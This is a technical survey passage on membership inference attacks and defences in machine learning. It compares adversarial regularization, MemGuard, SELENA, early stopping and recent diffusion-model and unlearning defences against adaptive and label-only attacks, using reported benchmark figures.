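Little work from 2025 and 2026 appears to train a generative model against a membership attacker. The clearest example is *Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models*, by Luo, Xu and colleagues, which first appeared in 2024 and was published at a conference in 2025. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a corrupted image, and generates images by removing noise step by step. Its prediction error tends to be lower on members of its training set. Luo and colleagues protect the images used for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a large model by training a few small matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged.

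Their opponent is a three-layer network that reads the model's loss on an image and its caption and estimates whether the pair is a member. They first added the opponent's gain $G$ to the training loss, as Nasr and colleagues had done. This stopped the attack but ruined the images. They then minimised a ratio instead:

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{adapt}}}{1-\lambda G}.$$

A weaker opponent has a more negative gain, which makes the denominator larger and the ratio smaller. Luo and colleagues argue that dividing limits the curvature of the objective, which makes training more stable.

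A fresh attacker trained on the finished model had the same design as the opponent and learned from the same known members and non-members. On a set of Pokémon pictures, its accuracy was 82.3% without the defence and 52.0% with it. The defence raised FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, from 0.20 to 0.32. The version that added the gain had an FID of 2.10.

Again, some information leaks even though the attacker's accuracy is near 50%. On a small set of celebrity faces, the fresh attacker's accuracy was 56.0%, but its AUC differed from 0.5 by 0.12. Luo and colleagues do not report whether it was above or below 0.5, but an attacker with some labelled examples could reverse the ranking if necessary and reach an AUC of 0.62.

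The defence also helped against attacks that used different information from its opponent, but less than against a copy of that opponent. One such attack trains a classifier on the model's gradients, which the opponent was not given. The defence reduced this attack's accuracy on the Pokémon pictures from 92.4% to 63.5%, leaving it about a third of its advantage over guessing. The accuracy of an attack using only generated images fell from 72.4% to 55.4%.

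Other recent defences for diffusion models have no opponent. Sterling, El-Laham and Bugallo (2025), in *Defending Diffusion Models Against Membership Inference Attacks via Higher-Order Langevin Dynamics*, add extra random variables to the noising process so that it corrupts sensitive data earlier. Guo, Han and Wu (2026), in *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing*, object that the existing adversarial method protects only the fine-tuning data, and limit instead what the model can learn from each image:

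1. They split the training set at random into ten subsets and train normally for five passes.
2. For each subset and each of 1,000 noise levels, they record how far the loss has fallen. They treat a large fall as a sign of memorisation.
3. At every noise level they exclude three of the ten subsets from the rest of training, favouring those with large falls.

Every image still contributes at the majority of noise levels. On CIFAR-10, image quality was slightly better with the defence than without it, with an average FID of 17.2 against 18.2. Guo and colleagues also used shadow models to train a new attacker, which had information on which subsets the defence had excluded and read gradients only at the remaining noise levels. On the defended model, it did better than the standard gradient attack, but worse than the standard attack did on an undefended model.

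It is less clear that the estimate of risk contributes much to the protection. Random subsets of 2,500 CIFAR-10 images should show almost the same average fall in loss at any given noise level, and the correlation between a member's fall in loss and the attacker's confidence was only 0.21. Guo and colleagues nevertheless report lower attack accuracy when they used the estimate to choose which training to exclude than when they excluded the same amount at random.

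### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of some training records, called the forget set, without retraining the whole model. *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (Di, Yu and colleagues, 2024) includes a membership attacker in this process. The models are image classifiers, but the defence addresses the similar problem of making training records look as if they had not been used in training.

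An auditor fits a linear classifier to separate the model's outputs on the forget set from its outputs on test images. The model then trains to keep its loss on the remaining data low while making the auditor less accurate. Each step fully solves for the auditor's best classifier and calculates how that classifier would shift if the model's weights changed. The theory requires an optimal opponent, and this method comes closer to one than alternating updates do, but it only considers linear classifiers.

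The results for forgetting a random 10% of CIFAR-10's training images were:

| Method | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the forget set | 92.9% | 50.7% | 14.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining data | 91.1% | 54.1% | 0.5 |
| Training the forget set on random labels | 92.2% | 52.2% | 0.8 |
| Training against the auditor | 89.4% | 52.0% | 1.5 |

Di and colleagues refitted the attacker on the finished model's outputs using ten-fold cross-validation, so the evaluation used a fresh attacker, though apparently of the same kind. The auditor was barely better than random labels by attack accuracy, and it lowered test accuracy by 2.8 points. It did better on the largest gap between the loss distributions of forgotten and test images, which was 0.048, compared with 0.099 for random labels.

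Fooling the auditor is the wrong aim when the forget set is a whole class. Even a model retrained without the class responds differently to images from that class than to other images, and the attack was right 99% of the time against such a model.

*SMI* (2026) warns of "illusory forgetting", in which a failed membership attack is mistaken for successful unlearning. The risk is greatest when the model was trained to make that attack fail. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) used membership inference to estimate a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, the parameter that limits how far the odds of any outcome can differ between an unlearned model and a retrained one. The lower bounds were very small for methods with a mathematical certificate but regularly reached the tens or higher for methods without one. At $\varepsilon=10$, the odds can differ by a factor of about 22,000. Di and colleagues'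 method has no such certificate. Newer unlearning work still often omits the harder test, against an attacker who exploits the method's design. For example, *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) uses a membership attack for evaluation but does not consider such an attacker.

### Language models

Recent defences for language models have mostly been built without an auxiliary opponent. *SOFT* (2025) obscures selected fine-tuning data, and *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning* (2025) trains the model to learn some tokens (word fragments) and unlearn others. Cost may be one reason. Strong attacks need reference models, which serve the same purpose as shadow models, and *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) notes that pre-training even one large model is often too expensive for researchers. A small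 network that takes only the loss as input, like the one Luo and colleagues used, would be affordable, but it would train the defence against a much weaker attack.

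## Why fooling the auxiliary opponent does not stop every attacker

The objective of adversarial regularization contains the highest gain that any membership attack could achieve against the classifier. The defender never computes that maximum, and instead trains against one network with one set of weights, whose gain cannot exceed it. If that gain drops to −0.69, the value for a discriminator that always returns ½, the defender knows that this network does no better than guessing, but another attack may still succeed.

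The maximum over all possible attacks would be useless anyway, because no change to the classifier could lower it. Nasr and colleagues write the attack as a function of the record, its class and its confidence vector, so a lookup table of the training set counts as an attack. It would have the highest possible gain, 0, against every classifier. Their actual network does not take the record as an input, but a table of members' vectors would do nearly as well, because two records rarely produce exactly the same vector. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove the related result that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a Gaussian distribution and a finite sample from it is always log 2, the largest possible value. "The strongest attack" therefore has to mean the strongest attack of some limited kind.

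### Limited capacity and few updates

A small example shows how a discriminator can be at its best and still miss an obvious pattern. Suppose it sees a single score for each record. Members always score 0.8, while non-members score 0.6 or 1.0 with equal chance. The discriminator is a logistic regression, $h(s)=1/(1+e^{-(a+bs)})$, so its expected gain is

$$\tfrac12\log h(0.8)+\tfrac14\log(1-h(0.6))+\tfrac14\log(1-h(1.0)).$$

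With $a=b=0$, the logistic discriminator returns 0.5 for every score. The derivative of the gain with respect to $a$ is then $0.25-0.125-0.125=0$, and the derivative with respect to $b$ is $0.2-0.075-0.125=0$. The gain is concave in $a$ and $b$, so no other logistic discriminator achieves a higher gain. This is because members and non-members have the same mean score, 0.8. Yet an attacker who labels a record a member when its score is between 0.7 and 0.9 is always right.

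The defence also stops improving at this point. With $b=0$, changing a score does not change the discriminator's output, so the classifier receives no gradient from the discriminator.

The choice of gain is part of the problem. A steep logistic curve centred on 0.7 would classify all the members and half of the non-members correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. But this curve has a low logarithmic gain because it is confidently wrong about the non-members that score 1.0.

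A network with one hidden layer could learn the correct rule. The discriminator that Nasr and colleagues used has about 800,000 weights, which is enough to learn a rule this simple, but any network of fixed size is limited in what it can learn. For generative adversarial networks (GANs), Arora and colleagues show that a discriminator with $p$ weights can fail to distinguish a rich distribution from one with only about $p/\epsilon^2$ different images, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\epsilon$ is the largest difference it can detect. In a rough test of this, Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, found that the variety of generated images grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off.

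Enlarging the discriminator creates a different problem, because a network with 800,000 weights can memorise much of a reference set of 20,000 records. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) explains that the set of possible discriminators must be large enough to identify the true distribution but small enough not to memorise samples.

The same conflict arises in choosing the number of updates. Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once per generator update rather than training it to completion each time, which would take too much computation and overfit a finite dataset. They argued that the discriminator stays near its best as long as the generator changes slowly.

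An experiment on a related problem suggests that a defence can fool its auxiliary opponent and still be vulnerable to a new attacker. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to classify tweets while hiding the author's race, gender or age from an opponent that read the network's internal representation. When they hid race, the opponent's accuracy fell to 49.0%. They then froze the representation and trained a new network of the same design as the opponent on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on new tweets. When they hid gender, the opponent again ended near 50%, but the defence lowered a new network's accuracy only from 60.1% to 58.5%.

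The opponent and the new network had the same design, so capacity cannot explain the difference between them. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the representation had not merely overfitted to its training data. Larger opponents helped only in some settings. Training against five opponents at once cut the new network's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%, but with ten opponents the main task could no longer be trained.

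Nasr and colleagues evaluated their defence with a newly trained attack network, so their results do not depend on the opponent's final weights. But the new network had the same design as the opponent and could miss the same leakage. Song and Mittal warn that attack networks can also understate leakage if their learning rate or number of hidden layers is poorly chosen.

### Convergence that nobody has shown

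The proof that training reaches equilibrium assumes an optimal discriminator at every step. Without that assumption, gradient steps can fail to reach equilibrium even in a very simple game, where one player chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both players follow their gradients in tiny steps, $x$ changes at the rate $-y$ and $y$ at the rate $x$, so $x^2+y^2$ stays constant. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains, for a game of this kind, that the players circle the equilibrium forever at their starting distance. Adversarial regularization has the players take turns, but in this game that does not bring them to the equilibrium either.

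Nasr and colleagues plot the classifier's loss and the discriminator's gain during training. Both curves level off, which they take as evidence of an equilibrium, but the same curves could appear if the discriminator had stopped learning.

The training game may also have no equilibrium. Arora and colleagues point out that a game between two networks of finite size can lack one, much as rock-paper-scissors has no single best move. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) proves this for some GANs whose generator cannot reproduce the real distribution. The classifier in adversarial regularization may face a similar restriction, since the same weights have to predict well and hide membership.

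Even a perfect solution to the objective would normally leave some leakage. Suppose a classifier treats members and non-members identically, and then moves a small distance $\delta$ towards fitting its members better. Its classification loss falls roughly in proportion to the move, by $a\delta$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence starts at its minimum, so it rises only with the square, by $b\delta^2$. The total change in the objective is

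$$-a\delta+\lambda b\delta^2,$$

which is lowest at $\delta=a/(2\lambda b)$. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks this distance but never removes it. The argument that the two distributions become identical avoids the issue by comparing only classifiers with the same classification loss. Training does not hold that loss fixed.

### One query and one confidence vector

The discriminator sees the classifier's answer to the record itself. An attacker can ask about other inputs too.

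Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, construct an extreme case in which a malicious supplier has altered the training software. For each member, the software uses secret keys to derive several meaningless-looking inputs, assigns each a label, and trains the classifier to return those labels. The classifier's output for the member itself need not change. An attacker with the keys derives the same inputs from a record and checks the labels. With 100 classes and three keys, a non-member would pass by luck about once in a million attempts. A discriminator given only the output for the original record could stay at ½ while this attacker was almost always right. Image classifiers that Yeom and colleagues trained this way lost very little accuracy.

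Ordinary training can cause a milder form of the same problem, weakening one attack while strengthening another. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* describes classifiers trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images together with shifted copies of each. With shifts of five pixels, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and the usual attack on the confidence vector became weaker. But an attack that submits 21 versions of an image and records which ones the classifier labels correctly became stronger, because the classifier was trained on shifted copies of members and labels them more accurately than shifted copies of other images. The classifier therefore leaked more about membership, even though it overfitted less by the usual measures.

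A defender could give the discriminator the classifier's outputs for all 21 versions, but this would require many more classifier evaluations during training and still leave out other kinds of query. An attacker with the classifier's weights has further options, such as *LeakBoost*, which uses the internal activations to build a new image for each record, designed to bring out differences between members and non-members that the loss or confidence alone would miss. Attackers can also combine methods, and *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* reports that such combinations are more powerful than the separate attacks.

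### A loss averaged over all records

The discriminator's gain is an average over records, so a few badly exposed records hardly affect it. Suppose 1% of records are unusual, and the classifier gives an unusual record's true class a probability of 0.98 if the record was in the training set and 0.05 if it was not. Of the other records, half get 0.98, a tenth get 0.05 and the rest get other values, whether or not they were in the training set.

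An attacker who knows how the classifier would treat a particular unusual record without training on it can determine its membership with certainty. The discriminator cannot, because its input does not include the record. That input is 0.98 for 50.5% of members and 49.5% of non-members, and 0.05 for 9.9% of members and 10.9% of non-members. Even the best discriminator with this input is right only 50.5% of the time, and its gain is 0.00015 above the value for guessing.

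With $\lambda=3$, hiding the unusual members completely would therefore lower the penalty by about 0.0004. To hide them, the classifier would have to assign their correct labels a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.98. This would raise each one's loss from 0.02 to 3.00 and the average loss by 0.03, about 70 times the reduction in the penalty, so the objective is lower when they are left exposed. In this example, a better discriminator with the same inputs would not help.

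Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) found in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* that the members still vulnerable in models that generalise well are often outliers within their class, such as noisy or hard-to-classify examples. Researchers dispute how many people an attacker could expose this way. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier evaluations often overstated the effectiveness of LiRA, the leading attack on individual records, partly because they targeted overconfident models.

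### What the equilibrium argument does guarantee

None of this makes the theory wrong for an attacker who sees exactly what the discriminator sees. If members and non-members produce the same distribution of vectors and true classes, no calculation on those inputs can separate them, however large the attacker's network is. Near-equality also gives some protection. If the true maximum gain exceeds $-\log 2$ by $J$, the best attack accuracy with that view is at most

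$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{2J}.$$

A $J$ of 0.005 limits the attacker to 55%, and a $J$ of 0.0002 to 51%. Because of the square root, a gain very close to its minimum can still allow a useful attack. The bound also requires the true maximum gain, so a defender who uses the trained discriminator's gain instead may get a limit that is too low.

Experiments support the defence's aim of reducing the distance between members' and non-members' output distributions. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) compares nine attacks and six defences on six datasets. The Jensen–Shannon distance between members' and non-members' entropy or cross-entropy predicted the attacks' success much better than the level of overfitting did. Making these distributions match would therefore be worthwhile, but it is hard to know whether they match. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains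 that a small distance under a restricted set of discriminators can mean either that the distributions are close or that the discriminators are too weak to detect the difference.

Comparing a classifier's outputs on members and non-members has to take the true class into account. The simplified formula that Nasr and colleagues derive for the best attack compares only how often each output vector occurs in the two groups. For example, suppose there are two equally common classes and a classifier always returns (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9). In each class, it labels every member and 60% of non-members correctly. Both vectors then occur equally often in both groups, so the formula gives ½. But an attacker who knows the true class can call the correctly labelled records members and be right 70% of the time, given equal numbers of members and non-members. The discriminator that Nasr and colleagues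 trained receives the true class, so it could learn this rule.

### The gap attack as a check

That rule is the gap attack, and its accuracy follows directly from two figures that most papers report. Let $a$ be the classifier's training accuracy and $b$ its test accuracy. On members, the attack is right whenever the classifier is right, a share $a$ of the time. On non-members, it is right whenever the classifier is wrong, a share $1-b$. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

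$$\frac{a+(1-b)}{2}=\frac12+\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

Yeom and colleagues prove a more general version. If the loss never exceeds $B$, an attacker can guess that an example is a non-member with probability equal to its loss divided by $B$. The attacker's advantage, defined as twice its accuracy minus one, then equals the average difference between test and training loss, divided by $B$. If the loss is 1 when the model misclassifies an example and 0 otherwise, this is the gap attack.

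The gap attack uses only the confidence vector and the true class, both of which the discriminator receives. If members and non-members really produced the same distribution of vectors and true classes, training and test accuracy would therefore be equal. None of the four defended classifiers in the 2018 paper met this condition:

| Defended classifier | Training minus test accuracy | Gap attack | Gap attack as averaged probabilities | Reported attack accuracy |
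|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 15.7 points | 57.9% | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Texas100 | 7.5 points | 53.8% | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 22.7 points | 61.4% | 52.6% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 12.7 points | 56.4% | 51.0% | 51.0% |

An attacker can achieve the accuracies in the "Gap attack" column without training anything. Comparing them directly with the reported figures would understate the attack network's relative performance, because those figures average the probabilities it gave to the correct answer. The column of averaged probabilities scores the gap attack in the same way. Suppose a discriminator's only input was whether the Purchase100 classifier had labelled a record correctly. Its best estimate of the probability of membership would be $0.922/(0.922+0.765)=0.55$ after a correct label and $0.078/(0.078+0.235)=0.25$ after a wrong one. On average, it would give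 the correct answer a probability of 52.3%.

On this measure, the attack network did slightly worse than the gap attack on Purchase100, clearly worse on AlexNet, equally well on DenseNet and better on Texas100. The direct comparison therefore exaggerates the network's failure, and on two of the four classifiers the network may have found everything the gap attack uses. The defended classifiers still leak as much as the gap attack can extract, even where the reported accuracy is 51%.

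The averaging cannot explain the result for AlexNet without the defence. The gap attack would be right 77.2% of the time there, or 68.2% when expressed as averaged probabilities, but the reported figure is 53.2%. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* recommends the gap attack as a routine check because, if an attack on the confidence vector does much worse than the gap attack, its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

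## Attacks rebuilt with knowledge of the defence

The gap attack requires no knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knows how the defence works can adapt by building a copy of the classifier, including its defence, and tuning the attack on the copy. Alternatively, the attacker can ignore whatever the defence alters and look for traces of membership elsewhere, such as in the predicted labels.

An attacker who knows about a defence can undo its apparent success. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) gives an example involving tokenizers, which split text into word fragments for a language model. Removing selected tokens cut a fixed attack's AUC to 0.548, close to chance, but attackers who knew about the removal and switched to a different statistic raised it to 0.694. Designers of defences often skip this test. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024)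 criticises many of them for using a weak attack or failing to adapt the attack to the defence.

By 2021, researchers had tried both kinds of adaptation on adversarial regularization and on MemGuard, which adds noise to the confidence vector. In the original evaluations, attack accuracy against both defences had been close to 50%.

### Thresholds tuned on a defended copy

Song and Mittal did without an attack network. Their attacks compute a single number from the confidence vector and compare it with a threshold:

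1. The attacker trains a shadow model with the same defence as the target. For adversarial regularization, this means training a discriminator alongside it. For MemGuard, it means adding the noise to its outputs.
2. The attacker queries the shadow model with its own members and with non-members, and computes the number for each record.
3. For each class, the attacker picks the threshold that best separates the shadow model's members from its non-members.
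4. The attacker queries the target with the record in question and compares the result with the threshold for that record's class.

The defence has to be part of step 1 because it changes where the threshold should be. Suppose an undefended classifier typically gives a member's true class 0.98, while a defended one gives members 0.70 and non-members 0.60. A threshold of 0.90, which might suit the undefended classifier, would label every record a non-member and score 50% against the defended one. A threshold of 0.65 would separate the two groups perfectly.

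The simplest number to use is the probability of the true class. Entropy is another candidate, since members' vectors tend to be more peaked, but it ignores which class is the right one. A classifier that is certain and wrong has the same entropy as one that is certain and right. Song and Mittal therefore designed a modified entropy. For a confidence vector $p$ and true class $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{Mentr}(p,y)=-(1-p_y)\log p_y-\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\log(1-p_i).$$

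Modified entropy falls as the true class gains probability and rises as any wrong class does. In the invented shopping example from the start, the member with 0.98 on its true class has a modified entropy of 0.0004, and the non-member with the less confident prediction has 0.69. If the classifier had put the member's 0.98 on a wrong class, the ordinary entropy would be unchanged, but the modified entropy would be about 12.

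Separate thresholds for each class also help. On Texas100 with adversarial regularization, they raised the accuracy of the true-class attack from 55.5% to 58.6%.

Song and Mittal trained their own classifiers with each defence and found much more leakage than the designers had:

| Defended classifier | Accuracy first reported | Gap attack | True-class threshold | Modified-entropy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
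| Adversarial regularization, Purchase100 | 51.6% | 58.1% | 59.4% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial regularization, Texas100 | 51.0% | 55.1% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| MemGuard, Location | 50.1% | 68.7% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| MemGuard, Texas100 | 50.3% | 74.2% | 74.1% | 74.0% |

For adversarial regularization, part of the increase may come from the scoring, since Nasr and colleagues averaged probabilities and Song and Mittal count correct guesses. The original attack network may therefore have distinguished members from non-members better than the table suggests. Either way, an attacker using a simple threshold is right 59.5% of the time, so the risk to the person whose record is at stake is the same.

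The defence removed roughly half of the attacker's advantage over guessing in Song and Mittal's tests. Without it, the best attack was right about 67% of the time on Purchase100 and 68% on Texas100. The discriminator was meant to keep the scores from revealing membership, but on Texas100 the thresholds still beat the gap attack by 3.5 points, so the scores held information about membership beyond whether the label was right.

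With MemGuard's noise, by contrast, the threshold attacks did no better than the gap attack on Texas100 and only 0.4 points better on Location. Without the noise, they had reached 79.4% and 78.1% accuracy. MemGuard therefore hid the membership information in the scores well from these attacks, but an attacker could still be right about 70% of the time using the labels alone. The attacks that had scored 50% failed to use even the information in the labels.

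### Comparing the defence with stopping early

Adversarial regularization lowers test accuracy, and a defender willing to accept that has simpler ways to reduce leakage, the most obvious being to stop training sooner. As training goes on, a classifier usually becomes more accurate but memorises more of its members. Song and Mittal saved an undefended classifier after every pass through the data and picked the version whose accuracy was close to that of the defended classifier.

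| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Best threshold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, adversarial regularization | 92.7% | 76.6% | 59.5% |
| Purchase100, stopped early | 92.9% | 76.4% | 59.2% |
| Texas100, adversarial regularization | 56.6% | 46.4% | 58.6% |
| Texas100, stopped early | 59.3% | 47.9% | 59.5% |

The early-stopped classifiers leaked about as much as those trained with adversarial regularization. On Purchase100, the two were nearly identical on every measure. On Texas100, adversarial regularization was 0.9 points better on privacy but 1.5 points worse on test accuracy, so neither method was clearly preferable.

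This is probably the most damaging result for the method, more so than the higher attack accuracies. It suggests that the protection came from fitting the training data less closely, and that the discriminator was an elaborate way to achieve this. The comparison is limited to two tabular datasets, one strength of the defence on each, and attacks that use a single confidence vector. A different $\lambda$ might have done better, but the designers would have to show that, and early stopping needs neither a second network nor a reference set to train it on.

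*Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) proposed SELENA, a defence that can beat early stopping and has no auxiliary opponent. The group included Nasr and Houmansadr, who had co-invented adversarial regularization, and Song and Mittal, who had shown its weaknesses. SELENA trains many sub-models on overlapping random subsets of the training set. It then labels each member using only the sub-models that were not trained on it, and trains the final classifier on those labels.

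At about the same test accuracy, an early-stopped classifier leaked more than SELENA on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Best attack, stopped early | Best attack, SELENA |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 58.1% | 54.3% |
| Texas100 | 66.0% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 58.3% |

The comparison is, if anything, unfair to SELENA, because it faced more kinds of attack. Tang and colleagues ran only single-query attacks against the early-stopped classifiers, but they also ran label-only attacks and one designed specifically against SELENA when testing their own defence. In that last attack, the attacker uses the members they already know to imitate the sub-models and estimate the labels on which the final classifier trained. It raised the best attack result on CIFAR-100 from 55.1% to 58.3%, so SELENA would have looked considerably better if they had left it out, as many designers do.

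Other standard methods against overfitting also compare well with these defences. Khalil and colleagues used Purchase100 to test dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With a dropout rate of 25%, test accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 87.5% for the original classifier, and the attack's AUC was only 0.519.

### Confidence masking

In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo and colleagues coined the term "confidence masking" for a weakness that MemGuard shares with several other defences. These defences obscure the membership signal that the confidence vector carries but leave the predicted labels almost unchanged. MemGuard and the 2020 purifier do this by design, as does rounding the scores or returning only the largest few. The paper also counts adversarial regularization as confidence masking, which is more debatable.

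Even before any experiment, it is clear that a defence that never changes a model's predicted labels cannot affect an attack that uses only those labels, however well it disguises the confidence scores.

It is less obvious how much an attacker can learn from labels. The gap attack uses a single query to check whether the model labels the record correctly, which gives only a yes or a no. To get a finer measurement, Choquette-Choo and colleagues query altered versions of the record, expecting that a member can be altered more before its label changes.

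The reasoning is clearest for logistic regression with two classes. If $w$ is the vector of weights and $b$ the bias, the classifier's confidence in the positive class is $c=\sigma(w^\top x+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The distance from $x$ to the boundary where the label changes, for a record on the positive side, is

$$\frac{w^\top x+b}{\lVert w\rVert_2}=\frac{\sigma^{-1}(c)}{\lVert w\rVert_2}.$$

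An attacker who knows a record's distance from the boundary therefore knows the model's confidence, up to a constant that is the same for every record. If a defence replaces a confidence of 0.98 with 0.70, the record is still 4.6 times as far from the boundary as one with a true confidence of 0.70, and the attacker can measure this without seeing either confidence. For deep networks the relationship is only approximate, and the evidence for relying on it is experimental.

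Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured robustness in three ways:

- **Augmentation.** The attacker rotates an image slightly or shifts it by a few pixels, and notes which versions the classifier labels correctly. A small network, trained on a shadow model's answers, turns the pattern into a guess. The rotation attack needs just three queries.
- **Random noise.** The attacker adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the label stays correct. For yes-or-no features, such as those in Purchase100 and Texas100, the attacker flips each one with a small probability.
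- **Boundary search.** The attacker starts from an image that the classifier assigns to another class, and moves it step by step towards the record while keeping it on the wrong side of the boundary. The distance left at the end is the estimate. Misclassified records get a distance of zero, so this attack includes the gap attack.

Boundary search is the most precise of these but needs about 2,500 queries per record on CIFAR-10, which cost about 25 cents at one commercial service's prices. With fewer than 300 queries, adding noise worked better. Even with fewer than 100, the attacks beat the gap attack by four points, so a query limit would have to be very tight to stop them, and an attacker could get around it by opening more accounts. *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a related signal, the number of steps an algorithm needs to turn the record into an adversarial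 example.

### Label-only attacks on MemGuard

In a setting favourable to the defence, Choquette-Choo and colleagues allowed MemGuard to change the confidence vector in any way that preserved the predicted label.

| Dataset | Gap attack | Vector attack, undefended | Vector attack, with MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas100 | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
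| Purchase100 | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census records) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 53.2% | 55.7% | 50.0% | 57.8% |

The last column had to be the same with and without MemGuard, because MemGuard doesn't change the labels. The experiment does show how strong the label-only attacks are. On Texas100 and Location they came within four points of the attack that used the full, unaltered vector, and on Purchase100 they slightly beat it. They can do this because they query the classifier thousands of times per record (10,000 for the tabular datasets), while the vector attack queries it once.

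Choquette-Choo and colleagues attribute the 50.0% scores to a failure to adapt. The vector attack had learned from undefended shadow models that high confidence means membership, and MemGuard had removed the high confidence. But judging by Song and Mittal's results, adapting the attack their way would only have brought it back to about the level of the gap attack. To do better on Texas100 or Purchase100, an attacker has to query the classifier again with altered records.

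These classifiers were easy targets. Most trained on no more than 10,000 records and overfitted badly, and the attacker knew their architecture, how they had been trained and each record's true class. Tang and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on classifiers that overfitted less. In the table below, the gap attack's accuracy follows from the training and test accuracies they report:

| Defence and dataset | Gap attack | Best attack on one confidence vector | Best label-only attack |
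|---|---|---|---|
| MemGuard, Purchase100 | 58.4% | 58.7% | 65.8% |
| MemGuard, Texas100 | 63.5% | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| MemGuard, CIFAR-100 | 61.5% | 68.7% | 69.9% |
| Adversarial regularization, Purchase100 | 56.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial regularization, Texas100 | 55.1% | 60.5% | 56.6% |
| Adversarial regularization, CIFAR-100 | 57.7% | 58.6% | 59.0% |

(The vector attack on MemGuard for Texas100 falls just below the gap attack, presumably because Tang and colleagues tested it on a particular sample of records.)

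The label-only attacks beat the best attack on the masked scores by seven points on Purchase100, but by only about one or two points on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-100, the noise did not mask the scores properly, since an attack using a single confidence vector beat the gap attack by seven points.

### Why adversarial regularization is a harder case

The results for adversarial regularization in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* are more mixed than the paper's claim to break both defences. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained classifiers on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and adjusted the defence until the usual vector attack was within three points of chance. Testing with that attack alone would have overstated the privacy the defence gave. The label-only attacks did significantly better because the defence had barely narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

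Against adversarial regularization, the label-only attacks gained at most three points over the gap attack, compared with twenty against MemGuard on Purchase100. Choquette-Choo and colleagues concede that adversarial regularization is "not entirely ineffective". The difference makes sense because adversarial regularization changes the classifier's weights, which also moves the boundaries between classes, while MemGuard leaves those boundaries unchanged. A classifier that has become less sure of its training members will often have boundaries closer to them too.

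Tang and colleagues' results support this finding. In all three of their tests of adversarial regularization, the label-only attack was within 1.5 points of the gap attack. Their Texas100 result also fits badly with the idea that the method merely masks confidence, because the attack reached 60.5% accuracy with the confidence vector but only 56.6% with labels alone. Song and Mittal had also found that the scores revealed more than the labels on this dataset.

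Adversarial regularization can also narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. In Tang and colleagues' classifiers, the gap shrank from 27.0 points to 10.2 on Texas100, but only from 16.8 to 13.4 on Purchase100. How far the method counts as confidence masking seems to depend on the dataset and on $\lambda$. Nothing in its training objective targets the gap directly, so a defender has to check whether the gap has closed.

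On small CIFAR-10 training sets, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that adversarial regularization strong enough to hold off label-only attacks had a significantly worse trade-off between privacy and test accuracy than other defences.

### Later benchmarks

Later evaluations of adversarial regularization disagree widely about how well it works. The attack accuracies below are for the best attack that each group tried:

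| Evaluation | Test accuracy, undefended → defended | Attack accuracy, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|
| Song and Mittal, Purchase100 | 80.9% → 76.6% | 67.6% → 59.5% |
| Song and Mittal, Texas100 | 52.3% → 46.4% | 67.8% → 58.6% |
| Tang and colleagues, Purchase100 | 83.2% → 78.5% | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| Tang and colleagues, Texas100 | 52.3% → 45.6% | 66.0% → 60.5% |
| Tang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 77.0% → 71.5% | 74.8% → 59.0% |
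| *Membership-Doctor*, CIFAR-10 | 69.3% → 65.8% | 82.8% → 77.1% |
| *Membership-Doctor*, CIFAR-100 | 32.5% → 32.0% | 97.6% → 97.4% |

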